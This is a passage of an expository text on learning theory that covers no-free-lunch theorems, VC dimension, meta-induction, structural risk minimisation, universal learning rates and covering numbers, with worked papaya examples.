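The bad distribution depends on the learner and on m. A learner that memorises labels would do well on it after seeing many more than 2m examples. So the theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for all distributions, but leaves open whether a learner might eventually succeed on each of them. The proof also relies on D being spread evenly over many objects. If three types make up 99% of the papayas at the market, a few dozen purchases will probably be enough to learn the labels of nearly all the fruit. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) works out a version of the theorem for distributions with limited Rényi entropy,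 a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

### Why learning requires finite VC dimension

The proof uses the class of all labellings only to ensure that any labelling of the 2m objects might be the true one. A smaller class also ensures this if it shatters those objects. Hence, if H shatters a set of size 2m, no learner given m examples can guarantee a true risk below 1/8 with probability above 6/7, even when some rule in H makes no errors.

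A class of infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every m, so no sample size is enough and the class is not PAC learnable. This completes the proof of the fundamental theorem for two labels. For the sine rules and a learner with 100 examples, the shattered set is 2, 4, 8, …, 2²⁰⁰. The result holds even if the learner can return rules outside the class and has unlimited computing time, because the argument depends only on the information in the sample.

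For a class of finite VC dimension d, the same argument shows that a learner needs at least d/2 examples to do better than these constants. The stronger lower bound of order d/ε comes from a less even distribution, which puts most of the probability on one point of the shattered set and spreads the rest over the others, so that a sample contains few of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw the philosophical moral that if someone can explain every phenomenon, their explanations are worthless.

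### The averaging theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the averaging results in the 1990s. Schaffer called his version a conservation law for generalisation performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, introduce the idea with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts before each meal, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories of the three mornings. A prediction rule must fix a guess for each of the seven situations possible before a meal, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

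The table shows the number of errors made by three of them. The last two guess "tasty" on the first morning because they have no previous day to go by.

| History | Always tasty | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

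Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and so would the columns for the other 125 rules. This is because a rule and a pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right, together determine the history. In this example, the first outcome matches the rule's first guess. That outcome determines the second guess, the second outcome is the opposite of that guess, and so on. Each of the eight patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history. If all histories have probability 1/8, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2.

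The version for classification follows from the pairing argument. For any set of sampled objects that leaves some objects unseen, every learner's error on the unseen objects, averaged over all labellings, is exactly 1/2. Wolpert counts only unseen objects to separate generalising from recalling. The result depends on how predictions are scored. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the label, always answering 1/2 has an average penalty of 1/4, while any rule that answers only 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 1/2.

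### Are all learners equivalent?

Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". One example compares *cross-validation*, which tests several learners on data held out from their training and picks the one with the fewest errors, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one with the most. In Wolpert's view, no purely formal argument favours either method, though Wolpert did not claim that they do equally well in practice.

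The philosopher Gerhard Schurz writes in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that the theorem can count as a mathematical proof of David Hume's scepticism about induction. Hume argued that nothing justifies the expectation that observed patterns will continue. Logic can't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that they stop. Past experience can't either, because appealing to it already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the parallel only for the first half of this argument, about logic. The theorems concern what mathematics can prove about learners without assumptions, and don't address the charge of circularity.

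They object mainly to the equal weighting. After two tasty mornings only TTT and TTN remain possible, and they have equal weight, so the probability of a third tasty morning is 1/2. After a thousand tasty mornings it would still be 1/2. Weighting all histories equally therefore amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from the past, so it is no surprise that no method learns under this assumption.

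A different weighting changes the result. Suppose that oatmeal is tasty each morning with the same unknown probability, and that all values of this probability from 0 to 1 are equally likely. TTT and NNN then have probability 1/4 each, and the other six histories 1/12 each. "Same as yesterday" now makes 1.17 errors on average, and "opposite of yesterday" makes 1.83. We don't have to accept this weighting either, but the example shows that the tie depended on the weights.

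Wolpert answers this by letting the weights over histories vary and averaging over all possible choices of weights. There are then "as many" weightings that favour one learner as favour its rival. However, this average treats the eight histories symmetrically, so each has an average weight of 1/8. Expected error is linear in the weights, so the result is the same as with equal weights from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that averaging over weightings only raises the same question one level up.

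Other critics had replied that the real world is not uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this concedes too much, because anyone who proposes another distribution over possible truths must justify it. They ask why there should be such a distribution at all. Learning theory assumes a single unknown D and assigns no probabilities to the candidates.

I find this persuasive against the claim of equivalence, which stands or falls with a weighting that nobody has justified.

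The worst-case theorem does not require weighting the possible labellings. It supports the weaker claim, which still holds, that every learner working from data alone fails on some problem where another learner would succeed.

### The hypothesis class as a second input

Even the weaker claim seems to threaten ERM, since ERM with any fixed class must fail on some task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that ERM takes both a sample and a hypothesis class (they call it a model) as inputs, and is undefined without the class. The class expresses the user's assumptions about the task, so ERM can fairly be expected to do about as well as that class allows.

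Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. For a finite class H and n examples, its expected true risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)), whatever the data distribution D is. Anti-ERM picks the rule with the *most* errors on the sample, and by the same argument its expected true risk falls below the highest in the class by at most the same amount. Suppose the best of 1,000 rules has a true risk of 10% and the worst 90%. With 1,000 examples, ERM then has an expected true risk of at most 16%, and anti-ERM of at least 84%.

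This looks inconsistent with the averaging theorem, which gives both methods an error of exactly 1/2. But a randomly chosen labelling of a trillion types agrees with each of the 1,000 rules on almost exactly half of them. The best and the worst rule therefore both have a true risk near 50%, and ERM cannot gain much by choosing among them. Anti-ERM can beat a coin toss while ERM loses to one, but with these numbers only if every rule in the class has a true risk within about six percentage points of 50%. Wolpert's restriction to unseen objects does not explain the difference. If all 2⁴⁰ types of papaya are equally common and the sample contains fewer than a million of them, the expected error on unseen types differs from the expected true risk by less than about one in a million.

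ERM is thus justified relative to a class, but the choice of class needs its own justification. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which belongs to the class of 361 functions of the form ax + b. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits the data, and it belongs to the class of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361 members. The first function predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. Provided the learner fixes the class before seeing the data, the finite-class bound is the same for both classes, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

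Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that any defence of a class appeals to earlier inferences, which relied on their own assumptions, and that this regress soon leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also concede that some methods do not divide neatly into a procedure and a class. In deep learning, the class can represent almost any function, and much of the effective restriction comes from how the training procedure searches it.

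### Following whatever has worked

Schurz has tried to answer Hume without assuming anything about the world. His method, *meta-induction*, averages the predictions of a pool of methods, giving more weight to those with better track records. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) states that, with K methods in the pool, the average score of meta-induction after n rounds is at most 1.77·√(ln K/n) below that of the best method so far. This holds for every sequence of events, provided that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000.

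Schurz justifies ordinary induction in two steps. He first uses mathematics to justify meta-induction, the strategy of following the most successful available methods. Experience then shows that inductive methods have been the most successful, so a meta-inductivist should follow them. A meta-inductivist would follow clairvoyants instead if they had the better record.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) objects that meta-induction also has an expected error of 1/2 when averaged over all targets. Meta-induction's guarantee compares it with the other methods on the same sequence. Such comparisons can favour one method without contradicting the averaging theorem, but Wolpert denies that they give a reason to prefer that method under conventional Bayesian decision theory. Wolpert calls the averages a tool for comparing algorithms and denies assuming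 that equal weights describe the world or anyone's rational beliefs.

Schurz replies that the averages still amount to equal weights. Over infinite sequences, equal weighting assigns probability zero to the set of worlds in which meta-induction outperforms inferior methods in the long run, although there are uncountably many such worlds. Wolpert had also constructed a case in which cross-validation does worse than guessing and its opposite does better. Schurz accepts the construction but points out that meta-induction's guarantee covers only methods in the pool. If the opposite method were added to the pool, meta-induction would eventually match its success.

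Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Wolpert thought Schurz favoured giving all frequencies equal weight, as in the second weighting of the oatmeal histories, and objected that statistical physics gives equal weight to patterns. Schurz denies ever having proposed equal weights for frequencies.

The two mathematical results are compatible. If all histories are weighted equally, each fixed method is right about half the time in almost every long history, so following the best one gains little. Schurz's guarantee still holds, but it only compares meta-induction with the available methods. It does not imply that any of them will keep succeeding, which is what Hume's sceptic doubted. Schurz claims only that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable.

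### The structure of real data

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) considers how compressible data are. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Almost all strings are incompressible. For a string of fair coin tosses, the probability that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can output it is at most about one in 500,000. Weighting all labellings equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on labellings with no structure that a short program could exploit.

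Labels in real data sets usually have structure that random labels lack. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on image and tabular data sets, then used each network to compress the labels. The compressed file contains the network and the information needed to correct its predictions. For most of the data sets, this file was much smaller than a list of the labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were fair coin tosses. Networks designed for images also did well on tables about subjects such as airline delays, which suggests that quite different tasks share some structure.

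A limit on complexity avoids the no-free-lunch theorems by shrinking the class. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of at most 1,000 bits. If one of them computes the true labelling of the trillion types of papaya, the realisable bound at ε = δ = 0.05 requires about 13,900 examples, compared with 15 trillion for the class of all labellings. The bound does not include the time needed to search through the programs.

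Compression provides strong evidence against the idea that every task needs its own specially designed learner, but it is less clear that this evidence can justify a preference for compressible labellings. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a "meta" version of the averaging theorem by treating each past problem as a single example whose label is the complete solution. If all sequences of problems are weighted equally, every solution to the next problem remains equally likely, however many problems have been solved. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that using the success of machine learning to infer that the world is simple is the reverse of explaining that success.

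The meta version also relies on equal weights, so it shows that we need some further assumption to learn about future problems from past ones, not that experience is worthless. For anyone who already accepts induction, the compressibility of past data is a good reason to expect compressible data next time, but it gives Hume's sceptic no reason to accept induction.

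## Polynomials of every degree: learning without one fixed sample size

A learner who doesn't know how complicated the truth is may not want to commit to one small class. Suppose the newcomer judges papayas by softness alone and calls a papaya of softness x tasty when p(x) > 0, where p is a polynomial. If p has degree at most n, its sign changes at most n times as x increases. By placing the roots between papayas, the newcomer can produce any labelling that changes at most n times, so the class Hₙ of these rules shatters any set of n + 1 points. It can't shatter n + 2 points, because alternating labels would change n + 1 times. Its VC dimension is therefore n + 1.

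The class of all polynomials, with no limit on the degree, shatters every finite set of points. Its VC dimension is infinite, so no single sample size is enough for every target. But the class is the union of H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each of which is PAC learnable. This suggests a weaker guarantee, in which competing with a polynomial of higher degree may take more examples.

### A sample size for each hypothesis

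A class H is *non-uniformly learnable* if there are a learner and a sample size function m(ε, δ, h) such that, for every ε and δ, every h in H and every distribution D, the learner, given at least m(ε, δ, h) examples from D, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose true risk is at most R(h) + ε. The sample size may depend on h, the hypothesis the learner is compared with, but not on D.

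*Understanding Machine Learning* shows that the non-uniformly learnable classes are exactly the countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension. The no-free-lunch theorem gives one direction. Given a non-uniform learner for H, let Gₙ contain every h in H for which n examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.1. Every hypothesis in H belongs to some Gₙ, so H is the union of these classes. If Gₙ shattered 2n points, some hypothesis in Gₙ would label them so that the learner had true risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which contradicts the guarantee. So each Gₙ has VC dimension below 2n.

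Some classes are too rich to be learned even without one fixed sample size. The class of all labellings of an infinite domain is an example, because it is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Suppose it were the union of such classes G₁, G₂, …. We can choose disjoint finite sets K₁, K₂, …, with each Kₙ too large for Gₙ to shatter, so Gₙ misses some labelling of Kₙ. A labelling of the whole domain that agrees with all these missed labellings belongs to none of the classes, which is a contradiction. This argument does not apply to the polynomials, which can label any finite set in every possible way but not an infinite one, since a polynomial changes sign only finitely many times.

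### Structural risk minimisation

To prove the other half of the characterisation, we need a learner that works for any such union. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave one in 1974, called *structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which is derived by applying the union bound once more.

Divide the permitted failure probability δ among the classes. Class n gets the share w(n)δ, where the weights w(n) add up to at most 1; for example, w(n) = 2⁻ⁿ. Let εₙ be the tolerance that uniform convergence guarantees for Hₙ with m examples and failure probability w(n)δ. The probability that any class breaks its own tolerance is at most the sum of the shares, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

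|Rₘ(h) − R(h)| ≤ εₙ for every n and every h in Hₙ.

The tolerance is wider for later classes, which have a higher VC dimension and a smaller share of δ. SRM returns the hypothesis with the lowest value of Rₘ(h) + εₙ, using the smallest εₙ among the classes that contain h. Write ĥ for this hypothesis and n̂ for its class. For any h in any Hₙ,

R(ĥ) ≤ Rₘ(ĥ) + ε_n̂ ≤ Rₘ(h) + εₙ ≤ R(h) + 2εₙ.

Once m is large enough to bring 2εₙ below ε, the true risk of the learner's chosen rule ĥ is, with high probability, within ε of h's, as non-uniform learnability requires. The learner can compute Rₘ(ĥ) + ε_n̂, which bounds the true risk of ĥ. The bound involving 2εₙ is less informative in advance, because nobody knows which class contains the best polynomial.

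For a worked example, store each coefficient in 16 bits. Class n then has at most 2 to the power 16(n + 1) members, and the finite-class bound gives

εₙ = √( ((16(n + 1) + n)·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

Suppose that on a sample of 1,000 papayas, the best polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 mislabel 21%, 12% and 8%. The table below compares them with δ = 0.05. Its last column assumes the same empirical risks on 10,000 papayas.

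| Degree | Empirical risk | Error term | Sum | Sum with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 13.8% | 34.8% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 12% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 8% | 25.8% | 33.8% | 16.1% |

Of the three, ERM would choose degree 10 on either sample, while SRM chooses degree 3 on the smaller sample and switches to degree 10 at about 6,150 papayas. Not knowing the right degree adds little to the error term here, which is 15.8% and would have been 15.5% if the newcomer had committed to degree 3 beforehand. But to come within 0.1 of the best rule, the newcomer needs about 10,000 papayas if that rule has degree 3, 26,500 if it has degree 10 and 239,000 if it has degree 100. The newcomer can't work out before sailing which of these applies.

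### Approaching the best possible error

A weaker guarantee lets the sample size depend on the distribution as well. A learner is *universally consistent* if, for every D, its true risk approaches, as the sample grows, the lowest risk that any rule can achieve, whether or not that rule belongs to a given hypothesis class.

The *k-nearest-neighbour rule* labels a new papaya by majority vote among the k most similar papayas in the sample. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such rules can be universally consistent. In Euclidean space, the rule has this property if k grows without limit while k/m shrinks to zero, according to *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020).

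A region where 60% of the papayas are tasty shows why k must grow. The best rule errs 40% of the time there. With k = 1, the rule copies the label of one neighbour, which disagrees with the new papaya 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, however large the sample. With 100 neighbours from this region, the majority vote matches the best rule more than 97% of the time. The ratio k/m must also shrink, so that the neighbours get ever closer to the new papaya.

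Stone's theorem covers any rule that takes a weighted vote of the sample, under three conditions listed in lecture notes from Ohio State University. The total weight on distant examples must vanish, the largest single weight must vanish, and the weighting must not inflate the expected average of any non-negative function by more than a constant factor. For nearest neighbours, the last condition depends on geometry. If papayas are compared only by softness, each can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most 2k others, which limits its influence. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) extends Stone's argument to a wider family of spaces with a similar property.

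The no-free-lunch theorem is a worst-case result and does not rule out a consistent learner, one that eventually succeeds on every distribution. But consistency is a weak guarantee. On a countable domain, even memorising the sample is universally consistent, since the sample eventually covers nearly all of the distribution's probability mass. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a way to make any non-uniform learner consistent on such a domain, which is to fall back on memorising if the learner's bound on the true risk is too high. This fallback would be an odd reason to prefer one learner over another.

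### Three speeds

Universal consistency guarantees no rate of convergence. For any learner and any sequence that tends to zero, there is a distribution that some rule labels perfectly but under which the learner's expected error exceeds the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes m. One such sequence is 1/ln m, which is still above 7% at a million examples. This result is for the class of all rules, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens for other classes when the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows.

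Their motive was that PAC bounds can mislead about learning curves. The worst distribution for 100 examples may differ from the worst for 1,000, and a PAC bound follows the worst one at each size. A real learner faces a single distribution, whose curve may fall much faster. They therefore let the constants in the rate depend on D. In the realisable case, taken to include distributions for which the class only comes arbitrarily close to zero error, they proved that every class of at least three hypotheses has one of three optimal speeds:

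- exponential, with an error of order e⁻ᶜᵐ for some c > 0 that depends on D;
- linear, with an error of order 1/m;
- arbitrarily slow.

Thresholds show the difference between the first two. If softness takes only the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner needs to see the closest values that occur on either side of the true threshold. Each has a fixed probability, so the chance of missing one shrinks exponentially with m. If softness can be any real number, papayas may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, and for every learner there is a distribution under which the error falls no faster than 1/m.

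The learning rates a class allows can be determined by analysing a game. In each round, an adversary names an object, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong, provided that some hypothesis still fits all the labels given so far. An exponential rate is possible exactly when the adversary cannot continue forever. For real-valued thresholds, the adversary can continue forever by always naming a point inside the interval where the threshold may still lie, so an exponential rate is impossible. In a version that is harder for the adversary, it names k objects in round k, and the remaining hypotheses must produce all 2ᵏ labellings of these objects. If the adversary can continue forever whichever labels the learner picks, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

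The class of all polynomials falls into the slow case, because a polynomial of high enough degree fits any further finite set of labels. This is consistent with its non-uniform learnability, because if the true rule is a polynomial of degree n, SRM's error falls at a known rate of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. SRM is slow only on distributions that no polynomial labels perfectly, although polynomials of increasing degree come arbitrarily close.

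A class with infinite VC dimension can also be learned quickly. Suppose there are crates of 1, 2, 3, … papayas, and each rule calls some papayas in a single crate tasty and all others not tasty. The class shatters every crate, so its VC dimension is infinite. But one tasty papaya identifies the crate and leaves finitely many rules, so Bousquet and colleagues obtain an exponential rate.

Reaching the optimal rate can require a specially designed learner, because a badly chosen version of ERM is arbitrarily slow on some classes that have an exponential rate. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) cites a result by Hanneke and Xu that ERM has four possible rates in the realisable case, the additional one being (log m)/m. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption of realisability. Finite classes keep their exponential rate. The same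 games divide infinite classes into three cases: rates as close to exponential as one likes, rates faster than 1/√m by a margin that depends on D, and arbitrarily slow rates.

These theorems describe the shape of a learning curve better than PAC bounds do, but the newcomer can't use them to work out how many papayas to buy, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution D.

### Simplicity and falsifiability

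SRM selects a polynomial of lower degree over one that fits the sample better. This looks like *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and raises the question of whether learning theory justifies that principle.

*Understanding Machine Learning* offers one justification. It treats each hypothesis as a class of its own and gives it the weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Of two rules with the same empirical risk, the one with the shorter description then has the smaller upper bound on its true risk. However, the book points out that another language could describe the longer rule in 3 bits and the shorter one in 100,000. The bound holds for any language fixed before the data arrive, so it does not favour rules that are simple in some absolute sense. Judea Pearl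 had made a related point in 1978, that a list of complicated rules has the same guarantee as an equally long list of simple ones.

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treat the guarantees as a matter of *reliability*, meaning that a method will probably select a rule close to the best available. Sterkenburg reports that they accept that SRM is reliable but describe it as trading fit against "something else". They avoid the word "simplicity" because the sine rules seem simple, with only one parameter, yet have infinite VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni supported SRM only by its universal consistency. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson rightly criticised them for this, since the bound for a given sample is much more informative.

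VC dimension is more closely related to an idea in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and he equated simplicity with falsifiability. He proposed a measure of falsifiability that was supposed to match the number of free parameters. Vapnik linked falsifiability to the richness of a hypothesis class. In 2009, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik compared Popper's measure with VC dimension and, like Harman and Kulkarni, argued that VC dimension measures falsifiability better.

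Polynomials illustrate the comparison. If n + 2 papayas of different softness have labels that alternate in order of softness, they refute the claim that some polynomial of degree n labels all papayas correctly. No finite number of them can refute the claim if the polynomial may have any degree. The sine rules have only one parameter, but for every m, some set of m papayas cannot refute them, however it is labelled. The comparison is exact only without noise. When labels are noisy, one badly labelled papaya does not refute a class, and the evidence against the class is a high empirical risk.

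Sterkenburg regards VC dimension as a measure of the simplicity of classes, not of single hypotheses. The measure is robust because it stays the same however one describes the hypotheses. Sterkenburg argued in 2025 that anyone who wants a guarantee of learnability needs a class of finite VC dimension, and that a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. One should therefore express one's prior knowledge in as simple a class as that knowledge allows. Advice to choose the simplest class regardless of prior knowledge would be absurd, since that class contains a single rule and leaves nothing to learn.

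Kelly's objection to such arguments is that Occam's razor should help to find true theories, not just accurate predictions, and that the connection between simplicity and truth should not depend on noise in the data. Sterkenburg grants that these points limit the scope of the whole framework. A more practical difficulty is that people often know too little to justify any small class, as the newcomer does with the polynomials. This difficulty led Sterkenburg to a second argument.

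### An ordering chosen in advance

In a 2026 sequel, Sterkenburg defends trading fit against simplicity, as SRM does. One objection is that SRM's guarantee depends on an ordering of classes that the user chose before seeing the data. The theory does not require ordering polynomials by degree. If the user put a small family of polynomials of degree 50 first, the bounds would favour that family. John Norton similarly argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts, and that an ordering of curves works if the early ones match the processes being studied. Preferring simplicity would then amount to assuming that the world is simple.

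Sterkenburg replies that a strategy can be wise even if one doesn't believe that its favoured case holds. Compared with ERM on the largest class, SRM can have a much smaller error term if the ordering suits the problem, and only a slightly larger one if it doesn't. For 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, the error terms, up to a common constant, are √((100 + ln(1/δ))/m) for ERM on the largest class and √((n + ln(1/δ) + ln 100)/m) for SRM, where class n is the first to contain the best hypothesis. At δ = 0.05, SRM's term is about 44% smaller for n = 25 and only 2% larger for n = 100. It is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes.

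This is little help to an unlucky user, because the bound for the largest class may already have been useless. But Sterkenburg adds that SRM gives some indication of whether the user has been lucky. For an early class, the empirical risk is close to the true risk, so if SRM selects a rule from an early class and its empirical risk is low, the user has reason to trust it. If the empirical risk is high, or the rule comes from a late class, the user has reason to reconsider the ordering.

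The reply answers the charge of circularity because it does not depend on early classes containing the truth. But it justifies less than Occam's razor as usually understood. It supports penalising rich classes within some ordering, but gives no reason to prefer a straight line to a cubic unless the user has already put straight lines first. It also compares upper bounds, and a method with a smaller bound need not have a smaller error. Finally, the guarantee requires an ordering fixed independently of the sample, so a newcomer who revises it after looking at these papayas needs a new sample before the bounds apply again.

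## Sets under a known distribution: covering numbers

Every guarantee so far has been for a learner who knows nothing about how the objects are distributed. The newcomer may know more if, for example, traders have recorded the colour and softness of every papaya sold in the last ten years, leaving only the taste unknown. If the learner knows exactly the distribution P of the objects without their labels, a class of infinite VC dimension may be learnable, because the learner no longer has to guard against the worst distribution.

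*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) remarks that assuming a known distribution arguably goes against the spirit of PAC learning, in which the distribution represents an unknown and arbitrarily complex environment. Researchers have still studied this assumption intensively, partly because it seems to make some classes computationally easier to learn. Suppose papayas have many yes-or-no features, each present independently with probability 1/2. A rule lists up to 100 descriptions, each a combination of features, and calls a papaya tasty if it fits at least one of them. A description that mentions 14 features fits one papaya in 16,384, so deleting every description that mentions 14 or more features changes the rule's answer on at most about 0.6% of papayas. Under another distribution, deleting them might change the answer on many more.

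### Distance between rules

Knowing P, the learner can compute how much any two rules differ. Define the distance between g and h as the probability that they disagree on a new object:

d(g, h) = P(g(x) ≠ h(x)).

If h is the true rule, the distance between g and h is the true risk of g. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, but two different rules are at distance zero if the set of objects on which they disagree has probability zero under P.

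The *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of rules in H such that every rule in H lies within distance ε of one of them. It is infinite if no finite number is enough. If softness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the distance between two thresholds is the gap between their cut-offs. One threshold therefore covers a stretch of length 2ε, and ten thresholds cover the whole class at ε = 0.05. The logarithm of N(ε) is the *metric entropy* of the class, which mathematicians had long used to measure the size of sets of functions.

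### The theorem of Benedek and Itai

Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991) that when some rule in a class is correct, the class is learnable under a known distribution P exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. They had called this condition finite coverability, and Kulkarni (1989) pointed out in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* that it is the same as finite metric entropy.

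To learn the class, take a cover at distance ε/2 with N = N(ε/2) members, and return the member that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Some member g lies within ε/2 of the true rule, so its true risk is at most ε/2. The learner succeeds if the empirical risk of g stays below 2ε/3 while that of every member with true risk above ε stays above 2ε/3. Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's for small probabilities, bounds the chance of failure by exp(−mε/48) for g and by exp(−mε/18) for each of the others. By the union bound,

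m ≥ (48/ε)·ln(N(ε/2)/δ)

examples are enough. This is the proof that Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, give. Benedek and Itai had the constant 32.

The lower bound counts what the labels can convey. Collect rules from H that are pairwise more than 2ε apart until no further rule fits. Every rule in H is then within 2ε of one in the collection, so the collection has at least N(2ε) members. Now fix the m objects in the sample. They can receive at most 2ᵐ labellings, so the learner can return at most 2ᵐ different hypotheses. By the triangle inequality, each of these lies within ε of at most one member of the collection. If the true rule is a random member, the learner therefore succeeds with probability at most 2ᵐ/N(2ε). A success probability of 1 − δ requires

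m ≥ log₂((1 − δ)·N(2ε)).

If N(2ε) is infinite, the collection can be as large as we like and no m is enough.

The two bounds can be far apart. For thresholds at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 2 examples and the upper bound, with the constant 32, is 1,696. A direct argument shows that 36 are enough, since the sample then very probably contains a papaya within 0.1 of the true threshold on each side. The lower bound assumes that each label can provide a full bit of information, but most papayas lie far from the threshold, and their labels add little once the learner knows roughly where the threshold is. In *Learnability and the Doubling Dimension*, Li and Long use a more local measure, the number of small balls needed to cover a ball of twice the radius. For half-spaces under the uniform distribution, their bounds are optimal up to a constant factor.

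The cover also works when labels are noisy. Replacing a rule by another at distance ε/2 changes its true risk by at most ε/2, whatever the labels. Applying the finite-class bound to the cover then gives a sample size of 8·ln(2N(ε/2)/δ)/ε².

### Finite sets

The theorem does not involve uniform convergence, and a simple class shows why. Suppose softness is uniformly distributed on [0,1], and each rule labels as tasty either finitely many softness values or all but finitely many. The class then consists of all finite subsets of [0,1] and their complements. It shatters every finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

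A finite set has probability zero, so each rule is at distance zero from either "nothing is tasty" or "everything is tasty". These two rules cover the class at every scale. The newcomer needs to taste only one papaya. If it is tasty, the newcomer declares all papayas tasty, and otherwise none. With probability 1, this hypothesis has zero true risk.

ERM can still fail on this class, because it may return the rule that labels the sampled papayas correctly and every other papaya not tasty. If every papaya is tasty, that rule has a true risk of 1. Kulkarni gave essentially this example to support a remark by Benedek and Itai that fitting the sample may not be enough. Uniform convergence also fails, because the set of sampled points has probability 0 but frequency 1 in the sample, however large the sample is.

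If we drop the complements and keep only the finite sets, all the rules are at distance zero from one another. ERM then always succeeds, since every rule has the same true risk, but uniform convergence still fails because the set of sampled points has probability 0 and frequency 1. So under a single distribution, a class can be learnable even though some ERM learners fail, and every ERM learner can succeed without uniform convergence. In the distribution-free setting, the fundamental theorem makes learnability, the success of every ERM learner and uniform convergence equivalent. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* therefore defines learning by minimal empirical risk separately from PAC learning.

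### Convex sets

Suppose the tasty papayas form a convex region in the plane of colour and softness, meaning that whenever two papayas are tasty, so is every papaya between them. This assumption is plausible and much weaker than assuming a rectangle. The class of all convex sets has infinite VC dimension. It shatters any set of points on a circle, because the polygon spanned by some of the points contains none of the others. Whether the class is learnable under a known distribution P depends on whether P concentrates on such points.

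Let P be uniform on the unit square. To bound the frequencies of all convex sets at once, we can divide the square into 80 × 80 cells. The boundary of a convex set crosses each grid line at most twice, so it passes through at most about 320 of the 6,400 cells, or 5% of the area. Each convex set K therefore lies between an inner set, the cells wholly inside K, and an outer set, which adds the cells on the boundary. If the frequency of every union of cells is within 0.05 of its probability, then the frequency of K is within 0.10 of its probability, because it lies between the frequencies of the inner and outer sets. There are finitely many unions of cells, so the finite-class bound guarantees this with probability 0.95 from about 888,000 examples. This figure is crude. A finer grid gives any desired accuracy, so uniform convergence holds.

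This argument needs more than a cover, because it traps each set between two others. The finite sets have a cover of one rule but can't be trapped this way. If finitely many outer sets, each of probability below 1, were enough, we could pick one point outside each of them, and these points would form a finite set that none of the outer sets contains.

Approximating convex sets by polygons gives an upper bound on the covering number on the square. A convex set in the square contains a polygon with k corners that misses an area of at most about 6.6/k², and the disc is the worst case. Moving the corners to a grid with spacing 1/k² adds an error of the same order and leaves at most about k⁴ possible positions for each corner. Taking k proportional to 1/√ε then shows that ln N(ε) grows no faster than ln(1/ε)/√ε, and a finer argument removes the factor ln(1/ε).

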